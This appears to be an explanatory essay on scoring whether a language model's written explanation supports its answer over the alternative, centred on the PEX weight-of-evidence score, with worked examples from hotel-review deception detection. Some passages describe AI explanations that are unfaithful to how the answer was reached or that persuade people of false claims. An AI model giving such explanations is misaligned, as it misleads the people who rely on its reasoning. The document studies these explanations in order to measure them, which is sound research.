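# Measuring whether a model's written explanation supports its answer over the alternative

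## Explanations that would fit either answer

A free-text explanation is a language model's justification of its answer in ordinary sentences. Models produce these explanations on request, and people who use an answer to make a decision may rely on the explanation to judge whether the answer is sound. The explanation can help them only if it supports the answer, meaning that it favours that answer over the alternative, the other answer the model could have given. A fluent, sensible explanation can lack this support altogether.

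Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, give an example from opinion spam detection, the task of deciding whether a customer review is truthful or deceptive. GPT-4 generated one explanation of why a hotel review was truthful and another of why the same review was deceptive. Both cited the reviewer's heavy use of positive language as evidence.

Zhao and Daumé's experiments use 800 truthful and 800 deceptive reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, so the question has a right answer. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), an earlier study of such reviews, reports that the truthful ones came from TripAdvisor and that paid online workers wrote the deceptive ones.

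Each of GPT-4's explanations makes sense when read alone. "A lot of positive language" can suggest a real review, because guests who enjoyed their stay tend to praise it, or a fake one, because people paid to promote a hotel praise it too. A reader who already knows which answer is being explained will supply whichever generalisation fits. Without seeing the answer, nobody could tell which one the phrase was meant to justify. The two explanations therefore give no reason to choose one answer over the other.

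Positive language may still be a useful clue. *Empath* (2016), which presents a tool for counting words by topic and emotion, compared truthful and deceptive reviews and found that the odds of joyous language were 2.3 times as high in the deceptive ones. An explanation would favour "deceptive" if it used this comparison, for instance by saying that the praise is warmer than real guests usually give, rather than only noting that the review is positive.

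### Why this answer rather than that one

Philosophers have studied the same gap in explanations of ordinary events. Lipton (1990), in *Contrastive Explanation*, held that we explain an event by giving its cause. But events have many causes, and most of them make poor explanations. Oxygen and a spark both caused the fire, for example, but normally only the spark explains it. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton looked for the reason in the question being asked. Many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", and explanations that answer them are contrastive. Which cause is worth citing depends on the alternative. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. It does not explain why India had a famine when another country with the same drought did not. India's failure to store food may explain that better.

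Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and listed contrast among four findings that he thought most AI researchers did not know. He calls the event that happened the fact and the event that did not happen the foil. In one example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door and is told that she was hot. That is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either. In the hotel review example, the answer given is the fact, the other answer is the foil, and positive language is a reason for both.

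A reason can explain an answer over one alternative but not over another. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods using a simple table of features, in which beetles and flies have six legs and spiders have eight. "It has six legs" explains why the program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", without any mention of eyes or wings. It doesn't explain why the label was "beetle" rather than "fly". That explanation would have to include the number of eyes, which the table lists as two for a beetle and five for a fly.

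An explanation of why a review is truthful may not explain why it is truthful rather than deceptive, even though a review cannot be both. Lipton rejects the view that explaining one outcome also explains why an incompatible one did not occur. If that view were correct, whatever explained Johnson's victory in a race would explain equally well why he won rather than any of the runners he beat, since only one runner can win. But if the race took place at high altitude, where Johnson does particularly well, the altitude explains why he won rather than Christie, who has no such talent, but not why he won rather than Williams, who is also a high-altitude specialist.

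The philosopher David Lewis proposed a test for such cases: the cited cause must be one that would not also have caused the alternative, had the alternative happened. Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. His wish to be near good friends does not explain the choice, since he had good friends in both places. GPT-4's appeal to positive language fails the equivalent test because the model gave the same reason for the opposite answer.

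Lipton finds Lewis's test too easy to pass. If Oxford had invited Lewis as well, the Monash invitation would still pass the test, but it would no longer explain why Lewis chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton therefore requires a cause of the fact that has no counterpart for the foil. By that standard, an explanation that cites one sign of a truthful review would fail if the review contained an equally strong sign of deception. Support is closer to Lewis's test, because it concerns whether the reasons in the explanation favour the answer, and they can do so even if the explanation omits reasons on the other side.

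Van Bouwel and Weber, whose work Miller reviews, hold that some why-questions are not contrastive and simply ask how a fact came about, typically out of curiosity. A measure of support doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because a classification task has a fixed list of answers and therefore a definite alternative. If the answer given is *a*, the alternative is not-*a*, which is just the other answer when there are only two. When there are more, not-*a* can cover several foils, and explaining "why *a* rather than not-*a*" becomes much more demanding, because a reason that rules out one foil may not rule out the others.

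In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) made contrast a design principle for explanations in machine learning, which should make clear why the model predicted one output instead of another. They observed that most existing methods explain only the predicted output. A contrastive explanation compares two outputs for the same input, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output ("had the reviewer named the room, the model would have answered *truthful*"). *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) also draws this distinction.

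### Plausibility, support and faithfulness

Whether an explanation supports an answer is a separate question from whether it convinces anyone or accurately describes how the model reached that answer.

**Plausibility** is whether the explanation convinces a reader, regardless of what produced the answer. Either of GPT-4's explanations of the hotel review may do so. A convincing explanation can also accompany a false claim. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found this with explanations of why news headlines were true or false. The researchers had GPT-4 estimate how likely the general public would be to believe that a premise supports the verdict given on a headline. The estimate covers only that verdict, so a premise could score well even if people would accept it just as readily in support of the opposite one.

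**Support** is whether the explanation favours the answer over the alternative. Zhao and Daumé quote an explanation based on a hotel review's lack of specific examples of poor service or quality. Someone who read only this would probably lean towards "deceptive", since a guest with a real complaint can usually say what went wrong.

An explanation is **faithful** if it reports what actually produced the answer. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, by Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, likewise requires a faithful rationale to reflect the model's decision-making process. Suppose a model answers "deceptive" because the review contains the word "Chicago", then explains that the review lacks specific examples. The explanation is convincing and favours the answer, but it is unfaithful. This example is plausible because *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*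 (2025) lists "Chicago" among the words that predict deceptive reviews of Chicago hotels. When asked to guess why, a language model suggested that deceptive reviewers often use prominent place and brand names.

An explanation can also be faithful without showing which answer it supports. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* used a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, so the researchers could see which words mattered most. One display highlighted the ten words with the largest weights in a review, all in the same colour, whether they counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive". People who saw it learned which words had influenced the prediction but not which answer each word favoured.

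Nobody can read a large language model's reasons in this way. Zhao and Daumé point out that one could write out the model's entire computation, but no person could understand it. The model's free-text explanation is primarily a justification in the sense Miller adopts, an account of why a decision is good that need not describe how the decision was made. This makes faithfulness hard to measure. Support is easier to measure because we can estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words.

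### How a model gives an answer and then explains it

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it assigns every possible next token a conditional probability given all the text so far. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A assuming B is true.

The order of the two terms in a conditional probability matters. Suppose a collection holds 100 reviews, 50 of them truthful. Forty reviews mention the price, and 30 of those are truthful. The probability that a review is truthful given that it mentions the price is 30 out of 40, or 0.75. The probability that a review mentions the price given that it is truthful is 30 out of 50, or 0.6.

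When a model is given a question with a short list of permitted answers, its next-word probabilities give the probability of each answer. Zhao and Daumé write this as *M*(*a* | *q*), the probability that model *M* assigns to answer *a* given question *q*. In their experiments, *q* consists of the full text of a review and a question about whether the review is truthful or deceptive.

To obtain an explanation, they give the model a longer prompt that repeats the question and the review, states the answer, and asks for the main reasons why the review is truthful or deceptive, depending on the stated answer. The rest of the prompt stays the same, so an experimenter can fill in either answer, including the one the model did not choose, and the model will explain it. This makes it possible to compare the two answers, but it also means the explanation is not guaranteed to have any link to whatever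 led the model to its answer.

The request is worded as "why *a*?" instead of "why *a* rather than not-*a*?", so it takes the stated answer for granted and omits the alternative.

The prompt also includes worked examples of explanations, written by GPT-4, which have some of the same weakness as its explanations of the hotel review. One example justifies "truthful" partly by citing specific details in the review, such as the room layout and the shabby furniture. Another justifies "deceptive" for a different review, first by citing a lack of specific details and then by citing the reviewer's story that staff brought the family a fish in a bowl, which GPT-4 calls "an uncommon and specific detail". GPT-4 therefore treats specific details as evidence of truthfulness in the first example and of deception in the second, where it also counts the lack of them as evidence of deception.

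The probability a model assigns to a whole explanation is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each word given the words before it. For example, if the model gives the words in "Lacks specific details" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after a prompt stating "deceptive", the whole explanation has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06. The same explanation would generally have a different probability after a prompt stating "truthful". The prediction-explanation consistency (PEX) score that Zhao and Daumé propose compares these two probabilities.

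### Odds and log-odds

Comparisons between an answer and its alternative are simpler in odds than in probabilities. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative:

odds of *a* = P(*a*) / P(not-*a*)

If a model gives "truthful" a probability of 0.8 and "deceptive" 0.2, the odds of "truthful" are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, or four to one. The odds of "deceptive" are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Odds of 1 mean the model favours neither answer.

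Odds are asymmetric, because those favouring the alternative lie between 0 and 1 while those favouring the answer can be any number above 1. Taking the logarithm makes them symmetric around zero, which corresponds to even odds. In the example, using natural logarithms, the log-odds of "truthful" are log 4, about 1.39, and those of "deceptive" are about −1.39. The sign shows which answer the model prefers.

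Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, so information that doubles the odds of an answer adds about 0.69 to its log-odds, whether the odds go from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100. The probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.67 in the first case, but only from about 0.98 to 0.99 in the second.

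## Scoring support by the weight of evidence

The weight of evidence is the change that a piece of evidence makes to the log-odds of a hypothesis. It is positive if the evidence favours the hypothesis, negative if it favours the alternative, and zero if it does not change the odds. The PEX score is a weight of evidence in which the explanation is the evidence and the model's answer is the hypothesis.

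I. J. Good's *Weight of Evidence* (1985) uses the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six one time in three. A six has a probability of 1/3 if the die is loaded and 1/6 if it is fair, so each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded. A roll other than six has a probability of 2/3 if the die is loaded and 5/6 if it is fair, so it multiplies those odds by 4/5. The weights of evidence are the natural logarithms of these factors, about 0.69 for a six and −0.22 for any other roll. Two sixes and a three add up to 0.69 + 0.69 − 0.22 = 1.16, which means that the three rolls multiply the odds by 3.2, whatever the odds were beforehand.

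### From codebreaking to explaining classifiers

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote about weight of evidence in 1878. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, Good (1979) credited him with giving that name to the logarithm statisticians use today. By 1985 Good was less certain, because Peirce's paper was obscure and seemed to contain a mistake, though its readers disagreed about what it was.

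Alan Turing arrived at the same idea in 1940 or 1941 while working on codebreaking, without knowing of Peirce's paper. He called the number by which evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis the "factor in favour" of that hypothesis. Good, his main statistical assistant in 1941, told him that this was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem. Statisticians now call the number the Bayes factor, and its logarithm is the weight of evidence. Good promoted the idea for decades and expected that juries, detectives and doctors would eventually express their judgements in these terms.

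In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) applied weight of evidence to machine learning classifiers, as the statistician David Spiegelhalter had advocated in a lecture the year before. Their hypothesis was the class the model predicted, and their evidence was the model's input, which they split into features or groups of features, each with its own weight. In one example, a classifier labelled a breast tissue sample malignant. The starting log-odds and the radius and area of the cell nuclei counted slightly against this label, but the nuclei's concavity and compactness counted very strongly for it.

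In 2021, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues developed the method further and based it on five design principles. They held that, besides being contrastive, explanations should be:

- exhaustive, so that they deal with every alternative (a cough alone doesn't justify a diagnosis of pneumonia, because other diseases cause coughs too);
- modular and compositional, so that people can take in a complex prediction in simple parts;
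- expressed in quantities that people can easily understand;
- parsimonious, so that they include only the most relevant facts.

Weight of evidence fits several of these principles. By definition, it compares two hypotheses, and the weights of separate pieces of evidence add up. It also keeps the evidence separate from the starting odds, which the 2019 paper lists as a principle of its own. People often neglect base rates, meaning how common something is before considering the evidence. The 2019 paper cites a well-known study in which most doctors overestimated the probability of breast cancer roughly tenfold.

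It is less clear whether people find the numbers easy to understand. The 2021 paper cites psychological research suggesting that human confidence follows log-odds, but seven of the ten machine learning practitioners in its own study struggled with prior probabilities during the tutorial. The ten rated their familiarity with weight of evidence at 0.9 on average, on a scale from 0 to 7. Most understood the weights themselves, but some confused a negative weight with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result.

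The two earlier papers treated the input as the evidence. Zhao and Daumé used the same formula for their PEX score, but their evidence is the explanation, which the model may have written itself. Because the question includes the hotel review, the score measures what the explanation adds when the model already has the review.

### The PEX score in two forms

Zhao and Daumé define the score by comparing how probable the explanation is after each answer. This is the direct score:

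C(*e*) = log [ P(*e* | *q*, *a*) / P(*e* | *q*, not-*a*) ]

Here *e* is the explanation, *q* and *a* are the question and answer as before, and P is the probability that the model assigns. The numerator is the probability of the explanation when the prompt states the model's answer, and the denominator is its probability when the same prompt states the other answer. Both use the same wording of the explanation, so the model doesn't write a second one.

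The other form measures what the explanation does to the odds of the answer. This is the odds-based score:

C′(*e*) = log [ P(*a* | *q*, *e*) / P(not-*a* | *q*, *e*) ] − log [ P(*a* | *q*) / P(not-*a* | *q*) ]

The term before the minus sign is the posterior log-odds, when the model has the explanation, and the term after it is the prior log-odds, without the explanation. The model answers the question twice, once with the review alone and once with the explanation placed after the review under the label "Analysis".

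Bayes' rule connects the two forms. It turns the probability of an explanation given an answer into the probability of an answer given an explanation:

P(*a* | *q*, *e*) = P(*e* | *q*, *a*) × P(*a* | *q*) / P(*e* | *q*)

The same rule holds for the alternative:

P(not-*a* | *q*, *e*) = P(*e* | *q*, not-*a*) × P(not-*a* | *q*) / P(*e* | *q*)

Both lines contain P(*e* | *q*), the overall probability of the explanation. It cancels when we divide the line for *a* by the line for not-*a*:

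P(*a* | *q*, *e*) / P(not-*a* | *q*, *e*) = [ P(*e* | *q*, *a*) / P(*e* | *q*, not-*a*) ] × [ P(*a* | *q*) / P(not-*a* | *q*) ]

In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and moving the prior log-odds to the other side gives

log [ P(*e* | *q*, *a*) / P(*e* | *q*, not-*a*) ] = posterior log-odds − prior log-odds

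The left side is the direct score and the right side is the odds-based score. They are equal if all the probabilities are consistent with each other under the rules of probability. A language model's responses to differently worded prompts may not be consistent in this way, so the scores can differ in practice. Zhao and Daumé use the odds-based score in their experiments.

Suppose a model gives "truthful" a probability of 0.8 after reading a review, and 0.95 after reading the review and an explanation. The odds of "truthful" rise from 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 to 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The explanation multiplies the odds by 4.75, and the PEX score is the natural logarithm of that factor, about 1.56. The same explanation scores −1.56 for "deceptive", because with only two answers the odds of one are the inverse of the odds of the other.

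We can check this against the direct score. The explanation would have to be 4.75 times as probable after "truthful" as after "deceptive", for instance with probabilities of 0.019 and 0.004. Its overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.019 + 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.016. The "truthful" term, 0.0152, is 95% of that total, as expected. A real explanation of several sentences would have far smaller probabilities, but the score depends only on their ratio. If the model assigned "a lot of positive language" the same probability after either answer, the ratio would be 1 and the score 0.

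The score does not show how probable the answer is after the model reads the explanation. An explanation that scores 1.56 would raise an answer's probability from 0.5 to about 0.83, but from 0.1 to only about 0.35. In the second case, the explanation supports the answer, but the model still prefers the alternative. An explanation that lowers an answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.8 scores −1.56, even though the model still favours the answer by four to one.

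### Units and the threshold of 2

Zhao and Daumé call an explanation consistent if its score is above 2 and inconsistent if its score is below 0. They have no name for scores in between, such as the 1.56 in the example, where the explanation made the odds almost five times as high.

The boundary at 0 means the same thing whatever the base of the logarithm, because the logarithm of 1 is always 0. The boundary at 2 depends on the base, which Zhao and Daumé do not state. A score of 2 means that the explanation multiplies the odds by about 7.4 if the logarithm is natural, or by 100 if it is base 10. Starting from even odds, the resulting probability would be about 0.88 or 0.99, respectively.

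Turing called the unit of weight of evidence a ban when the logarithm is base 10 and a natural ban when it is natural. The name comes from Banbury, the town where a printer produced the sheets on which the codebreakers recorded their weights. A deciban is a tenth of a ban and multiplies the odds by about 5/4. Good thought this was roughly the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive. A score of 2 is about 8.7 decibans if the logarithm is natural and 20 if it is base 10.

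Zhao and Daumé cite Good's 1985 survey and the 2021 paper for their threshold. The 2021 paper mentions a threshold of 2 and credits it to Good, as the 2019 paper does, but both use it to decide which features are important enough to show to the user, since a prediction may depend on dozens of them. The threshold applies to the size of each weight regardless of its sign, so the display would include a feature with a weight of −3 and leave out one with a weight of 1. The total can exceed the threshold even when no single weight does, since five features with a weight of 1 each add up to 5. Neither paper uses the threshold to decide whether an explanation as a whole supports a prediction.

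The 2021 tool uses natural logarithms, as its output shows. In one example, it reports a probability of 0.99 for the predicted class and posterior log-odds of 4.60, which is the natural logarithm of 99-to-1 odds. The base-10 logarithm would be about 2. The tutorial that the practitioners read mistakenly gives the base-10 value of 0.30 for the logarithm of 2 in one place, but its guide to the strength of evidence uses natural logarithms. The table below reproduces that guide and adds a base-10 conversion in the last column.

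| Strength of evidence | Factor by which the odds rise | Weight in natural logarithms | Weight in base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not worth mentioning | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1.15 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Substantial | 3 to 10 | 1.15 to 2.3 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Strong | 10 to 100 | 2.3 to 4.61 | 1 to 2 |
| Decisive | over 100 | over 4.61 | over 2 |

By this guide, a score of 2 is "substantial" in natural logarithms but on the edge of "decisive" in base 10. The PEX score probably uses natural logarithms, since software for language models normally reports them, so "substantial" is the more likely reading. Base 10 is still possible despite the credit to Good, because he and Turing used decibans, a base-10 unit, in their wartime calculations.

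Labels such as "strong" are conventions. A theorem of Turing's, that the factor in favour of a wrong hypothesis is 1 on average, gives a cut-off a more definite meaning. If the die is fair, a six favours "loaded" by a factor of 2 and any other number gives a factor of 4/5, so the average is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. Since a factor cannot be negative, a wrong hypothesis can receive a factor of 7.4 or more at most 1 time in 7.4 (about 14% of the time), and a factor of 100 or more at most 1% of the time.

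The theorem applies to the direct score if the model picks each word of its explanation in proportion to the word's probability. If it writes many explanations of why a review is deceptive and we score them as explanations of "truthful", at most 14% of them can score above 2 in natural logarithms. Turing also showed that the average weight of evidence in favour of a true hypothesis is never below zero, so the direct scores for "deceptive" of explanations written for "deceptive" must average at least zero, although individual ones can be lower. Neither result is guaranteed for the odds-based score, because it comes from different prompts.

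### Choosing the alternative when there are several answers

Zhao and Daumé tested only tasks with two answers and left larger sets to future work. The formula still applies to larger sets, but someone has to decide what not-*a* stands for, and the choice can change the score a great deal. According to the 2021 paper's tutorial, not-*a* could be one other answer, all the others together, or any group of them.

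Take a question with three possible answers, A, B and C, and an explanation of why the answer is A. Suppose the model gives this explanation a probability of 0.02 after A, 0.02 after B and 0.0002 after C. The explanation fits A and B equally well, and fits C a hundred times less well.

The score for A against B is the natural logarithm of 0.02 / 0.02, or 0. The score for A against C is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.61. Neither score depends on the probability the model assigned to each answer beforehand.

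**Against all rivals together.** To find the probability of the explanation given "not A", we have to average its probabilities after B and C, weighted by how probable the model thought B and C were. If the prior probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the average is

(0.4 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.0002) / 0.5 = 0.01604

The score is the logarithm of 0.02 / 0.01604, or about 0.22. Swapping the prior probabilities of B and C lowers the average to 0.00416 and raises the score to about 1.57.

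| Prior probabilities of A, B and C | A against B | A against C | A against B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0 | 4.61 | 0.22 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0 | 4.61 | 1.57 |

The explanation and the prior probability of A are the same in both rows. The score in the last column is higher in the second row because the model initially gave C the highest probability among the alternatives to A, and the explanation makes C very unlikely. The explanation does not help distinguish A from B. It raises the probability of B from 0.1 to about 0.17, because part of C's lost probability goes to B.

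A score against all rivals together therefore depends on some of the base rates that weight of evidence is supposed to keep separate. Good recognised this in his 1979 paper, calling the Bayes factor "especially 'Bayesian'" when a hypothesis or its negation is composite (covers several possibilities). The direct score also takes more work to compute, because the prompt has to state a particular answer. The experimenter would need to find the explanation's probability after each rival, then average the results.

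**Ruling out groups in turn.** Alvarez-Melis and colleagues thought that a comparison with all the alternatives at once would rarely be useful when there are many, as when a doctor compares one disease with a hundred thousand others. Their algorithm makes a series of smaller comparisons:

1. Start with all the possible answers.
2. Divide them into a group to keep, which must contain the predicted answer, and a group to rule out.
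3. Calculate the prior log-odds of the group to keep against the other group, and the weight of evidence from each part of the input. Show these to the user with the total weight.
4. Discard the group that has been ruled out, and repeat until only the predicted answer is left.

Some sets of answers have natural groups. A doctor might explain why a disease is viral rather than bacterial, then why it is flu rather than another virus. When there are no natural groups, the algorithm searches for the split with the largest total weight of evidence, minus a penalty for groups much larger or smaller than half the list. Because each step roughly halves the list, a thousand answers would take about ten steps.

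The researchers tried this with a classifier that sorted news articles into six channels. It gave one article a 0.75 probability of being a business article, and the tool explained the prediction in three steps.

| Kept | Ruled out | Prior log-odds | Weight of evidence | Posterior log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business, social media, world | Entertainment, lifestyle, technology | 0.03 | 1.96 | 1.99 |
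| Business, social media | World | 0.02 | 3.74 | 3.76 |
| Business | Social media | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.92 |

The evidence contributed almost all of the posterior log-odds in the first two steps. In the last step it contributed slightly less than the prior log-odds, which favoured business because the data contained more business articles than social media ones. A single comparison with the other five channels would have hidden this difference. With stepwise explanations, seven of the ten practitioners accurately answered questions about why the model had not predicted certain channels.

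With A, B and C, the algorithm would rule out C first, with a weight of 4.61, and then compare A with B, with a weight of 0. The user could see that the explanation gives no reason to prefer A to B. But the scores depend on the grouping. With prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, ruling out B first would give −0.18 for A and C together against B, then 4.61 for A against C. The scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which groups were compared.

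### An explanation that rules out only one rival

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true ("entailment"), makes it false ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). An explanation for "contradiction" has to show that the premise makes the hypothesis false, not just that the hypothesis may be false, since it may also be false when the answer is "neutral".

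Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, had a version of GPT-3 label pairs of sentences and explain each label, and found that some explanations did not support the chosen label over the alternatives. In one pair, the premise was that a temple to Jupiter stood on a site in Roman times and that the first Christian church, Saint-Etienne, followed in the fourth century. The hypothesis was that Saint-Etienne had a temple to Jupiter and performed rituals during Roman times. The model chose "contradiction", but its explanation ended with the statement that this "may or may not have been true" and was not stated in the context.

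That is a good reason to reject "entailment", but it is also close to the definition of "neutral". A model that applies the labels correctly should give the explanation a high score for "contradiction" against "entailment" and a negative score for "contradiction" against "neutral". The score for "contradiction" against the two together could be positive or negative, depending on the probability the model assigned to each of them before the explanation.

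One of the researchers judged the explanations for a sample of 35 pairs without knowing which of two prompting methods had produced them. The researcher judged that 67.8% of the explanations for "contradiction" supported their label, compared with 88.2% of those for the other labels. The sample is small and one person gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so the result does not show what PEX scores these explanations would receive. It suggests that explanations often fail to exclude a neighbouring answer. With only three possible answers, it is easy to score an explanation against each rival separately and look at the lower of the two scores. For the Saint-Etienne explanation, the lower score should be the one against "neutral".

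## Properties a measure of support should have

Researchers have proposed many ways to measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and these often disagree. In *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007) listed eight formulas and gave an example in which each formula ranks the same four pieces of evidence in a different order, so choosing weight of evidence for the PEX score needs some justification. The usual approach is to decide which properties a measure of support should have, then check which formulas have them.

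The formulas below leave out the question *q* to save space, but every probability still assumes that the model has it.

### Four properties and their proofs

An explanation should score zero if it is equally probable after either answer. Weight of evidence has this property because it is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. A sentence that a model is likely to write about almost any hotel review therefore doesn't score higher just because it is probable.

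Swapping the answer and the alternative should reverse the score's sign without changing its size. This property, antisymmetry, holds because log (*x* / *y*) = −log (*y* / *x*). An explanation therefore cannot support both answers. Eells and Fitelson (2002), in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, call this property hypothesis symmetry. They argue that when exactly one of two hypotheses is true, there is a fixed amount of belief to divide between them, so one must lose whatever the other gains. They don't claim the argument is definitive, but they could not think of a counterexample.

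Antisymmetry applies to a single text. GPT-4 wrote two differently worded explanations of the same hotel review that both cite positive language, yet each could score above zero for its own answer, possibly because of the rest of its wording. To test the shared reason, an experimenter would have to separately score the sentence that states it.

Additivity makes this possible. The score of a whole explanation should be the sum of the scores of its successive sentences. Suppose the explanation consists of two sentences, *e*₁ and *e*₂. The probability of both is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first:

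P(*e*₁, *e*₂ | *a*) = P(*e*₁ | *a*) × P(*e*₂ | *e*₁, *a*)

The same holds for not-*a*. Dividing one line by the other and taking logarithms gives

W(*e*₁, *e*₂) = W(*e*₁) + W(*e*₂ | *e*₁)

where W is the weight of evidence in favour of *a*. Suppose "The review names no room or member of staff" has a probability of 0.02 after "deceptive" and 0.01 after "truthful". Its weight is log 2, or 0.69. If the next sentence then has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, it adds log 1.5, or 0.41. The whole explanation has probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002, and its weight is log 3, or 1.10, which is the sum of the two. This is useful because Zhao and Daumé's explanations usually contain two or three reasons, and a total score does not show which of them did the work.

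The second term is the weight of *e*₂ for a reader who already has *e*₁. If the second sentence only repeats the first in other words, it should add almost nothing, so a model can't raise its score by repeating itself. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues state the property this way in their 2019 paper. The appendix to their 2021 paper gives a simpler version, which adds the separate weights of the two pieces of evidence. That is correct only if the pieces are independent under each hypothesis, as a naive Bayes classifier assumes. For a sentence and its paraphrase, the simpler version would count the same reason twice and give 1.39 instead of 0.69.

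The order of the sentences affects how much of the total each one receives. If the paraphrase came first, it would receive the 0.69 and the original would receive almost nothing. The total for a given text is the same however we divide it.

Finally, the score should not depend on how probable the answer was beforehand. Otherwise it would partly reflect how confident the model was before it saw the explanation, which would make it hard to compare explanations of different reviews. With two answers, the direct score has this property because its formula contains only the probabilities of the explanation after each answer. It loses this property when not-*a* covers several answers, as in the earlier example with A, B and C.

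The odds-based score subtracts the prior log-odds, but this does not guarantee that the score is independent of the prior. When a model is almost certain of its answer, an explanation might barely move it, even if the same explanation would have moved it a long way had it started at even odds. Whether this happens depends on the model.

### Good's derivation

Good showed that weight of evidence is essentially the only measure that meets three conditions:

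1. The weight depends only on the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false.
2. The posterior probability of the hypothesis depends only on the weight and the prior probability.
3. Weights add up in the way described above, with each new piece of evidence weighed in the light of the earlier ones.

He defended the first condition with the example of a trial. He could not see how the weight of the evidence could depend on anything except the probability of the evidence if the accused were guilty and its probability if the accused were innocent.

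By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by *x* / *y*, where *x* and *y* are these two probabilities. By the second condition, two pieces of evidence with the same weight must change any given prior probability to the same posterior probability, so they must have the same ratio *x* / *y*. The weight therefore determines the ratio. If the weight also changes continuously with *x* and *y*, the ratio also determines the weight, which either always rises or always falls as the ratio rises. Good chose the rising version, so that more favourable evidence has a higher weight.

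We can therefore write the weight as F(*r*), where *r* is the ratio. The ratio for two successive pieces of evidence is the product of their separate ratios, so the third condition becomes

F(*r*₁ × *r*₂) = F(*r*₁) + F(*r*₂)

Two of the properties follow from this equation. Setting both ratios to 1 gives F(1) = 2F(1), so F(1) must be 0. Setting *r*₂ to 1 / *r*₁ gives 0 = F(*r*₁) + F(1 / *r*₁), which is antisymmetry. Doubling the ratio must also add the same amount to the weight wherever the ratio starts. The only increasing functions that satisfy the equation are logarithms. The only remaining choice is the base, which sets the unit.

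A measure can be contrastive without meeting all three conditions. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues note that the first condition is sufficient but not necessary for an explanation to be contrastive. Each rival measure fails to meet at least one condition.

### The difference, the ratio and other rivals

The most obvious measure is how much the explanation raises the probability of the answer:

difference = P(*a* | *e*) − P(*a*)

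The rise in the answer's probability is zero when the explanation changes nothing. It is antisymmetric, because any probability the answer gains comes from the alternative, and additive, because successive rises add up to the total rise. But it depends on the prior probability, so changing the prior can reverse how it ranks two explanations.

Suppose one explanation raises an answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.75 and another raises it from 0.9 to 0.99. The first gives more support if we measure the difference in probability, which is 0.25 against 0.09, but the second gives more if we measure weight of evidence. The first explanation raises the odds from 1 to 3, for a weight of log 3, or 1.10. The second raises them from 9 to 99, for a weight of log 11, or 2.40. The second explanation removes nine tenths of the alternative's probability, while the first removes half.

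The difference cannot exceed one minus the answer's starting probability. If a model starts by giving the answer a probability of 0.99, the best possible explanation scores 0.01. Good objected that a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 and a rise from 3/4 to 1 have the same difference, even though the second ends in certainty. A rise of that size from 0.9 is impossible because it would end at 1.15.

The ratio measure divides the two probabilities instead of subtracting them, usually with a logarithm so that no change gives zero:

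ratio measure = log [P(*a* | *e*) / P(*a*)]

The ratio measure also depends on the prior probability, and it is not antisymmetric. When an explanation raises the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.99, the answer scores only 0.10, but the alternative, which falls from 0.1 to 0.01, scores −2.30. The same explanation therefore seems to give the answer almost no support while counting heavily against the only alternative.

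Kemeny and Oppenheim proposed a different formula in 1952:

K = [P(*e* | *a*) − P(*e* | not-*a*)] / [P(*e* | *a*) + P(*e* | not-*a*)]

Dividing the top and bottom by P(*e* | not-*a*) gives (*r* − 1) / (*r* + 1), where *r* is the Bayes factor. The weight of evidence W is the natural logarithm of *r*, so this equals tanh(W / 2), which rises steadily from −1 to 1. The measure therefore ranks explanations in the same order as weight of evidence. A PEX score of 2 becomes 0.76, and a score of −2 becomes −0.76.

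This measure is not additive. A reason with a Bayes factor of 3 scores 0.5, but two independent reasons with that factor score 0.8 together instead of 1. However, a few extreme scores cannot dominate an average, whereas extreme weights of evidence can.

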